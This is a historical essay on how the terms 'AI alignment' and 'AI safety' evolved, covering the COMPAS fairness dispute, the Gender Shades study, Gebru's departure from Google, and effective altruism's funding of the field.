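The word "alignment" spread quickly in 2018. A weekly newsletter by the researcher Rohin Shah adopted it in April, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. In November DeepMind researchers published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which defined the problem as making agents "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the term to general readers in October 2020. By then Russell himself was using another term, "the problem of control", which appears in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

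### Krueger's account

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was later a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, thinks tactics had a lot to do with these changes. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), he writes that people worried about extinction took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable, and did so by widening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The plan partly worked, but then many people with no particular interest in extinction used the phrase too. One of Krueger's fellow directors at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher.

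Krueger had helped promote that longer term. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how 29 technical research directions might each help prevent human extinction. They focused on extinction rather than catastrophes in general because it was relatively concrete and nearly everyone would agree that it mattered. Four years earlier, Amodei and his co-authors had left such risks out, partly because they also wanted to be concrete.

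Critch and Krueger thought that no AI system of 2020 could cause extinction, but that work on present systems might still matter, since a method that makes cars safer might carry over to more powerful machines. It might also fail to do so and leave people with a false sense of security. They added that fairness and accountability, which most researchers did not count as safety problems, could become matters of survival if AI gained great power over the world, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. Their view does not fit "safety" inside "ethics" or the reverse, because some of the work that would prevent extinction is not usually counted in either field.

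Krueger was close to the events of 2015, and Amodei and his co-authors thanked him for detailed feedback on their paper. But he wrote his account ten years later and wished the original concern had stayed in view, so his account needs to be checked against documents from the time.

The best evidence for Krueger's account comes from January 2014, when Steinhardt advised MIRI to win over researchers by starting from badly engineered software. He later helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which took roughly this approach. MIRI had already chosen a bland name in 2013 to put academics at ease, and the White House symposia show that there was real resistance to overcome. So the wish for respectability that Krueger describes existed before 2016.

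The record is less clear about the word "safety". Amodei and colleagues wrote that people in public discussions often called the prevention of accidents "AI safety", which suggests that the label was already common. Nobody in these documents proposes the word to make the subject sound broader. Amodei and colleagues also explained their choice of problems by saying that talk about superintelligence tended to be imprecise, a reason that could be true as well as convenient.

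In 2020, Krueger and Critch wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk openly and at length. One possible reason they gave was that researchers explain their work through smaller problems "for the sake of concreteness", and they cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for this. They called this practice "a feature, not a bug", because it might help people who cared about different problems work together. By 2026, Krueger saw it as an attempt to gain legitimacy that had diluted the subject. He may have become franker, or he may have reinterpreted the past after seeing how it turned out.

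### Did the research change the words?

A simpler explanation is that researchers began to study different things and needed different names for them. "Friendly AI" suited a self-rewriting machine that someone would design from scratch. Burden and colleagues describe how early theorists mostly reasoned about ideal agents that maximise a quantity, whereas from 2012 deep learning produced working systems that people could test. A researcher who trains a neural network by reward has to worry about the reward, and "reward hacking" describes that worry better than "unfriendliness".

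In his answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think, Russell also connected "value alignment" to inverse reinforcement learning, a way for machines to learn people's goals by observing their behavior. For example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee. It learns to help the owner get coffee without wanting coffee itself, and "alignment" is a reasonable word for that relationship.

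Changes in research do not explain MIRI's change of terms well, though. MIRI replaced "Friendly" with "aligned" in under a month, in successive drafts of the same agenda. Its research stayed the same, and the published version still included its older problem of a machine that must trust its successor. When MIRI started a second line of research in 2016, on machine learning, it kept "alignment" and retitled the first agenda to distinguish the two.

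Research explains much more of what happened after 2020. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger himself gives most of the credit to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. Given a list of fruits with their French names and then the word "Apple", it would likely supply "Pomme", but it did not reliably follow instructions. Developers had to train it further to use its abilities on request. This gave many engineers a practical reason to distinguish what a system can do from what it tries to do, and "alignment" was the word available for the second. The spread of "safety" probably owes more to tactics, and that of "alignment" more to research.

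### The words in 2026

A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. When Krueger wrote his doctoral thesis in 2021, "alignment" referred more specifically to extinction than "safety" did. Much of the AI industry has since adopted "alignment" for the everyday work of getting language models to do what people want. "Safety" has again become shorthand for existential risk, although it also covers a wider range of harms, and some people now say "security" instead.

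Courses for newcomers try to distinguish "safety" from "alignment". In *What is AI alignment?*, written for a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Jones (2024) uses "safety" for reducing any harm from AI and "alignment" for one part of that, making systems try to do what their creators intend. One of his examples of misalignment is an image generator that exaggerates stereotypes, so his use of "alignment" covers some of what the 2016 paper had left to fairness researchers.

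That partly answers Snoswell (2023), who objected in *What is 'AI alignment'?* that Silicon Valley's interest in alignment led it to neglect bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. But a company can underpay the people who label its data and still get a model that does exactly what it intended. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in October 2023, argued instead that alignment researchers who spoke of saving humanity were in practice solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". The work on GPT-3 and its successors fits that description, and it also gave most engineers their first reason to take alignment seriously.

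People have not settled on a term for preventing extinction from AI in particular. A commenter in *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought "AGI existential safety" was the most popular term that was reasonably clear. That term is long, which may be why people keep returning to shorter ones.

Krueger is most worried about companies calling a model "aligned". The word may mean only that the model follows instructions, not that anyone could safely trust it to act alone, and it doesn't show how the company knows. Krueger writes that developers who say this mean that the model seems aligned to them. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI had held that a system that merely seemed to meet the challenge would not be enough, and that people would also need a solid theoretical understanding of why they could be confident in it.

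## How AI ethics became a field of its own, 2014–2021

On 12 December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers met in Montreal for a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, part of the large machine learning conference NIPS. The workshop's organisers, Hardt and Barocas, wrote in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* that people were growing anxious about the use of machine learning in hiring, health care, education and policing. A White House review earlier that year had warned that decisions based on large collections of data could discriminate unintentionally.

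Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was writing a book on the subject, described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for help getting jobs that paid over $200,000. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. Sorelle Friedler spoke about how programs that sort job applications can discriminate even without access to race, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example. She and her colleagues proposed ranking applicants within their own group and comparing only those rankings. O'Neil noted that this was essentially affirmative action, which she favoured.

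O'Neil wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody else had been thinking about these questions in 2011. By 2018 enough people were thinking about them to support a separate conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York that February. PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) lists 17 papers, on subjects such as predictive policing, targeted advertising and a child-abuse hotline. The field's most famous dispute, over a program that predicted crime, had already taken place by then.

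### The COMPAS scores

COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The defendant answers a questionnaire when booked into jail, and the program returns a score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against black people. Its story, *Machine Bias*, opened with two people arrested for thefts worth about $80 each. An 18-year-old black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had already served time for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft.

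Two cases prove very little, so the reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and searched court records for new arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method, which used two years of records for 7,214 defendants and counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of black defendants as low risk.

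Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own figures supported the company. Among those with higher-risk scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read such a score in roughly the same way whatever the defendant's race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they were measuring different things.

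Suppose, for example, that a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it labels high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it labels low risk, so each label means the same for either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 75 |
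| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Everyone who reoffends | 40 | 30 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as such a person in group B. The program treats everyone's answers the same way, but more people in group A reoffend, so it labels more of that group high-risk, and a constant 40 per cent of those labels are wrong.

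The programmer could try to even this out by moving 15 of group B's low-risk people into the high-risk pile. Three of them would reoffend and twelve would not, which would raise the share of harmless people labelled high risk to 31 per cent, close to group A's. But only 18 of the 40 people in group B's high-risk pile would then reoffend, or 45 per cent. The label would mean something different for each group, which Northpointe had set out to avoid.

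Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from a single equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly labels high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it wrongly labels low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of *p*, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

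Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version, for scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions: a score should correspond to the same probability in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. They proved that a method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A method can come close to satisfying all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. The result also applies to judges who estimate risk in their heads, so replacing software with human judgment would not avoid the trade-off.

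Kleinberg initially hoped to solve the problem. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. Its follow-up story, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reported that four groups had independently reached the same result. Chouldechova found a way to reinterpret the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. After her change, a higher-risk label was correct for 69 per cent of black defendants and remained correct for 59 per cent of white defendants. She acknowledged that equal outcomes would require treating people differently, which American law may not allow on the basis of race.

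Even given the theorem, one standard can suit a particular use better than the other. If a high score keeps someone in jail, the people with most at stake are those who would have done nothing wrong, and ProPublica's standard describes what happens to them. If a high score gets someone a place in a support programme, a mistaken one does much less harm. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Her proof is a good illustration, since it shows that people have to choose between the standards but doesn't settle which one they should choose.

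The proof also takes the base rates as given. "Reoffending" in this data means a new arrest, and the police may arrest black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a similar point about prior arrests, which racial profiling can influence. Some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent may therefore reflect policing, and no adjustment to the scores can show how much, because nobody has a separate record of who committed crimes.

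*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had applied the two-year cutoff incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 per cent to 45. The error hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. Broward County officials said that neither the story nor the research had led them to change how they used the scores.

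In the same months of 2016, Amodei and his colleagues were writing about robots with badly chosen objectives. The researchers studying COMPAS faced a harder version of that problem, because people disagreed about what the objective should be and would have kept disagreeing no matter how well the program did what its designers intended.

The theorem also shaped the new field, perhaps too much, by giving computer scientists an exact problem. Many of them worked on mathematical definitions of fairness. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 224 papers and abstracts the conference had published from 2018 to 2021. It concluded that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance.

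### Gender Shades

In a paper at the 2018 conference, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, examined whether commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph worked equally well for everyone. Developers usually checked such products on existing collections of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80 per cent of the people in one collection, and 86 per cent in another, had lighter skin, so a product could do badly on dark-skinned women and still get a high overall score.

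So Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, made a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Half of the six countries were African (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and half were Nordic (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), and the researchers chose them partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

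| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Each product was right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall. These averages obscure the gap in Microsoft's results, which had no errors for lighter-skinned men but were wrong about a fifth of the time for darker-skinned women. Analysing skin tone and gender separately would also have obscured part of the problem, since Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

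The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the Nordic ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were good and consistent and included every skin type. Darker women still had by far the highest error rates, and they accounted for all of Microsoft's errors. Skin colour may not be the whole cause, as Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. They tested only how well software guessed gender, not how well it recognised suspects, a task for which police were already using software.

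In 2019 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies had quickly released new versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women, in Microsoft's case under 2 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, still had error rates above 20 per cent for the same group. The comparison is decent evidence that publishing the results led the three companies to improve their systems. People working on superintelligence could not show a similar result, because they had no product to test.

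### Crawford's argument

Some people in the new field thought the older worry about superintelligence was getting in their way. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016. She wrote that the warnings of Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called them a distraction from the racism and sexism that engineers were already building into software. She said the loudest voices were "affluent white men", for whom a superintelligent predator might well be the biggest threat, but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced discrimination.

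That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made the case to scientists in *Nature*. They had helped organise the White House's symposia on AI that summer. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Hospitals and courts were using AI, but there was no agreed way to measure its effects on people over time.

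One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia would develop complications. It worked well in general but advised doctors to send people with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, so the hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care. As a result, few of them appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program rated them as low risk. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the hospital's rules and insurance arrangements along with the algorithm, and to ask whether anyone should build a given system at all. The example would have fitted just as well in the paper by Amodei and his colleagues, as an accident caused by misleading training data.

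Crawford's charge of distraction was plausible as a claim about attention in 2016, when a remark by Hawking could get wide newspaper coverage. It is weaker as a claim about money. Musk's gift of $10 million was tiny beside what companies were spending on AI, and much of the first round of grants went to work on present systems. Research on fairness also grew very fast in the years when the fear of superintelligence was supposedly crowding it out. The wealth or race of the people who held that fear does not show that they were wrong, although it may explain why they found superintelligence more pressing than biased courts. Crawford's stronger point was that the people already harmed by AI had little say in which dangers counted as important.

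The argument continues in O'Sullivan's Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which criticises technology leaders who tell the public that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. People used the word "distraction" again in 2023, when thousands signed open letters about AI.

### Principles and "ethics washing"

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI's panel had met in 2009. More than a hundred people attended and produced a list of 23 principles, including only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Over a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed the list.

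The list covered both sets of concerns. Thirteen principles came under "ethics and values", including privacy, shared prosperity and the alignment of AI with human values. Under one of them, any AI system used in a court's decisions should give an explanation that a competent person could check. COMPAS, whose formula was a trade secret, gave no such explanation. Five more principles came under "longer-term issues", including strict controls on AI that improves itself and the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. None of the 23 principles mentioned bias or discrimination, although ProPublica's story had appeared eight months earlier.

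More than a dozen other groups issued principles soon afterwards, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), and the number kept rising. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 such documents, nearly all less than four years old. Transparency was the most common theme, appearing in 73 of them, but no principle appeared in all 84. They also found that the same word often had different meanings in different documents. Fairness was probably one such word, given the dispute over COMPAS.

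Critics began to speak of "ethics washing", by analogy with companies that advertise their concern for the environment while they go on polluting. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who made this charge, was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission had asked to write guidelines for trustworthy AI. He was supposed to help draft a list of "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. In April 2019 he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that members from industry had insisted on removing the term "red lines", and that the final text referred only to "critical concerns". He thought companies were encouraging ethical debate to delay binding laws.

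The aim may have been to delay legislation, but in Europe that did not work for long. The European Commission proposed a law on AI in 2021. The law, which took effect in stages from 2025, bans several uses of AI.

In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the American military. That June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons. Belfield attributes such successes to employees' bargaining power, since companies badly needed the few people who could do this work. So the pledge had a practical effect while its supporters could enforce it, but Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

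### Near-term and long-term

By 2018 people commonly divided these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term", and used the labels for two groups of people as well as two sets of problems.

Two conferences that February illustrate the division. The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) took place in New Orleans three weeks before the fairness conference in New York. AIES's announcement, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed value alignment alongside biased data and lost jobs. Its *Program Guide* (2018) listed the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the sponsors, and the opening evening included a public discussion of superhuman intelligence. No paper at the New York conference had "alignment" or "superintelligence" in its title. Both groups could therefore meet at AIES from the start, but the researchers who had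 built the fairness field also had their own conference.

Several people tried to reconcile the two sides. In 2018 Seth Baum, who ran a small institute on global catastrophes, published *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He called the factions "presentists" and "futurists", but thought the division that mattered was instead between researchers who built AI because it was interesting and those who wanted it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists both wanted AI to benefit society, so they could work together to change the habits of researchers who built it out of interest. He advised emphasising near-term AI in practice, because more researchers and officials cared about it.

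Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019) that the near-term and long-term problems were connected. Decisions about existing systems could set rules and habits that would be hard to change later. A government that learned to audit a risk score, for example, would be better prepared to audit a more powerful system.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They pointed out that people used the two terms for at least four different distinctions:

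- whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced;
- whether its effects come soon or last far into the future;
- whether those effects are well understood or speculative;
- whether they are moderate or extreme.

Current technology can have effects that are long-lasting, uncertain and severe. Recommendation software, for example, could gradually damage people's ability to agree on facts. Such a problem does not fit clearly under either "near-term" or "long-term", and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect it.

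This was the best analysis of the three, but it had little effect on how people talked. One likely reason is that all five writers worked at institutes with close ties to research on existential risk, so a specialist in discrimination could reasonably have read Baum's advice to emphasise near-term AI as a recruiting tactic. Another is that the main issue was Crawford's complaint about who was setting priorities and whose suffering they overlooked, rather than time. A better classification of research topics did not address this. The two groups also had separate conferences and, increasingly, separate funders, so researchers in either group could build a career without the other's approval.

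### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru had moved to Google after "Gender Shades" and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In autumn 2020 the two wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others about the risks of large language models, which Google used in its search engine. In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

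Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and agreed on a better process for the future. Otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. In a message to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, she also complained about how the company treated people from minorities and advised colleagues to stop working on its diversity programmes. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately.

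Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks, and that it left out too much relevant research. For example, he said, it discussed the energy that large models use without mentioning newer and more efficient methods. He also said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, that Google had not met them, and that the company respected her decision to resign.

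Gebru said she had been fired. She had offered to discuss a leaving date, but Google ended her employment at once, citing her email to the mailing list as a reason. Colleagues said that Google often approved papers at short notice. Over two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Gebru said she would leave if her conditions were not met, which gives Google some grounds for calling it a resignation. But Google chose the date and gave her conduct as a reason, as employers do when they dismiss someone. A week later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said he was sorry that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, but he did not say the company had been wrong. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential files. She had been searching her email for evidence of how the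 company had treated Gebru.

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021 and listed Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. The largest models had grown from about 340 million adjustable numbers to more than a trillion in roughly two years. The co-authors thought developers should consider the costs before building even larger ones.

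"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender and her colleagues, described the risks of building ever larger language models. Training them took a great deal of electricity, and the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives, were unlikely to get a model that worked in their language. Developers collected the training text from the internet, where young men in rich countries write more than their share. Some filters removed pages containing certain sexual words, and with them many pages written by gay and transgender people. More text did not mean a wider range of views, and the collections had become too large for anyone to know what was in them. The paper recommended that developers gather no more text than they could document.

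The title refers to their third argument. A language model, they wrote, works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, with no reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they naturally assume that a person produced the fluent sentences. A model could therefore mislead people, or be used to mass-produce extremist propaganda, while seeming to know what it was talking about.

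Dean's complaint about energy had some merit. The paper repeated an estimate of the emissions from one especially energy-intensive way of designing a model, and David Patterson and other researchers, most of them at Google, calculated in 2021 that the estimate was about 88 times too high. The comparison to a parrot has held up worse. Models now solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in their training text, and "stitching together" describes this poorly, whatever one thinks about whether models understand meaning. But the paper's argument about data does not depend on the comparison, because a model that reasons well can still have learned its picture of the world from an unrepresentative part of humanity.

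The paper raised some concerns close to those of AI safety researchers, who also feared that companies were building systems they did not understand. It did not draw that connection, and Gebru later became a prominent critic of effective altruism. Her departure raised a problem for both groups, because much of their research took place inside the companies it was meant to scrutinise. When Laufer and colleagues surveyed people involved with the FAccT conference, the complaints included its close ties to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, so the survey can't show how common that view was. Gebru's own answer was to start a research institute outside the industry in December 2021.

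## Effective altruism as funder and recruiter

Gebru (2022), who had started her own institute a year earlier, accused effective altruism of "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. By then the movement was the main funder of research on extreme AI risks outside the big companies, though one of its two largest donors had gone bankrupt a month before her article. It also ran many of the clubs, courses and job boards that brought people into the field.

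### How the movement came to AI

Effective altruists first focused on poverty. A group of Oxford academics coined the term "effective altruism" in 2011, and early members compared charities by how much good each dollar did, which led many of them to fund malaria nets and deworming pills. Some took the best-paid job they could find to give more away, which they called "earning to give".

Effective altruists also compared whole causes by asking how many individuals a problem affected and how badly, how little money it already attracted, and how much difference more money could make. AI risk did very well on the second question because hardly anyone worked on it. A donor who took the danger seriously could reasonably think that one more researcher would matter more there than in global health, where many thousands of people already worked. It was harder to judge how much difference more money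 would make, and in 2015 donors had little evidence that Andrew Ng's doubts about this were wrong.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how effective altruism increasingly influenced the rationalists from the early 2010s. Almost from the start, the network around MIRI worried about very capable AI but also helped people to build it. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's largest donor, who became the company's first investor.

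### Open Philanthropy and FTX

Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell. Nearly all its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors to wait, ended up directing something like the fund he had proposed, and he soon began making grants.

Open Philanthropy spent $1.2 million on technical AI safety in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, and its spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. Single grants account for most of the early growth. The 2015 figure matches its contribution to the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference, and most of the 2016 figure went to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Without that grant, its spending would have doubled that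 year instead of growing more than sixfold. It funded policy research separately, and in 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. One count puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2024 at about $28 million. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published under the organisation's new name, Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for the same year, six times as much, because it includes security and "fieldbuilding", which covers recruiting and training people. On this wider count, commitments rose to $351 million in 2025, so the 2021 peak appears only in the older series.

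For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second donor of the same size. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had gone into finance and then made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. It promised about $160 million across its causes. By August it had announced $18.7 million in identifiable grants to AI safety, and its total for the field may have been about $32 million. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI models that might be working against their developers, received $6.6 million in July.

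FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund stopped paying, and some groups had to return money they had already received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

The lost grants were smaller than the publicity suggested. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $42.3 million, more than twice the total of the Future Fund's named grants. The collapse of FTX did more lasting harm to the movement's reputation than to its funding. It also showed how much a young field could depend on the honesty of one donor whom nobody in the field was able to audit.

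### Government money

Governments began to spend large sums on AI safety in 2023, when Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. Britain's research agency ARIA later set aside £59 million for a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and Australia promised A$29.9 million over four.

A table posted online in July 2026 lists 323 events in the field since 2005, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Its compiler concluded that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023. The government sums in the table total about $339 million, nearly all of it since that year, but Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million. The comparison is rough, because several of the government figures are announced budgets and the total omits the British institute's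 running costs of about £50 million a year. Still, philanthropists continue to fund the field alongside governments.

In the same table, work on foundations and strategy, such as Bostrom's, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 (six of only nine) to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical research rose to about 60 per cent. The compiler warns that the number of events partly reflects the effort spent searching, since the recent years come from a thorough search of original documents and the early ones mostly from people's later summaries. The record 24 organisations founded in 2024 may partly result from that difference. The shift towards technical work is easier to believe, because it fits what MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the companies were doing.

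### An epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, started studying this network in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. She said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they began with the list of projects the FTX Future Fund had paid for. They then interviewed people in the field and read its forums and career guides. They published their study in 2024.

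They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and also shares ways of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four places where they looked for it:

- **Forums and career advice.** On LessWrong and similar sites, people publish arguments without peer review and build on one another's posts within days. The career service 80,000 Hours told readers that work on AI's extreme risks was important, tractable and neglected, and its job board sent them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.
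- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. An early date makes the work urgent for donors and for students choosing a career.
- **Research papers.** Much of the work appears online first, and its readers are often people who already share its assumptions.
- **Prize competitions.** A donor offers money for the best answer to a question, which draws in outsiders and tells them which questions matter. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of how soon human-level AI would come and how dangerous it would be.

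Funding and recruitment together explain how a small group acquired so much influence. A student reads a forecast on a forum, attends a donor-funded course, gets a job through a job board and writes papers that the next student reads. When ChatGPT made politicians and journalists take an interest in AI at the end of 2022, this community already had researchers, think tanks and polls to offer them.

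The study by Ahmed and her colleagues weakens one kind of evidence about the danger of advanced AI. If donors pay people who fear extinction to research the danger, forecast it and teach it, then growth in the number of people who say they fear it is weak evidence of how large the danger is. The study did not set out to test whether advanced AI is dangerous, and its method could not have shown this. Epidemiologists also share values, train one another's students and rely on a few funders, and they are often right about epidemics.

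Ahmed was sceptical. She said the community had few measurable successes because it defined AI safety so loosely. She wanted interviewers to ask its leading figures what everyone would lose if they turned out to be wrong. She also noted that the argument for supporting AI safety because it was neglected was out of date, since so much money had arrived.

### The critics' case

Gebru accused effective altruism of making AI more dangerous in the name of safety. She described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and wrote that it was driving the whole field's research agenda.

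The funding record gives her argument considerable support. Open Philanthropy's largest early safety grant went to OpenAI, which later started the commercial race with ChatGPT. In 2022 FTX and its associates put about $500 million into Anthropic, more than 25 times what the Future Fund granted explicitly for AI safety. Some of the research also contributed to the race. Training models on people's judgements began partly as safety work and became the standard way to turn a language model into a product. The number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

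It is much harder to show that the movement caused the race. Microsoft alone put billions into OpenAI, and Google had been building large language models for its own reasons. But effective altruists had chosen to fund and staff companies at the front of the race because they wanted careful people there. They can hardly take credit for caution at those companies without accepting some responsibility for how fast the race has moved.

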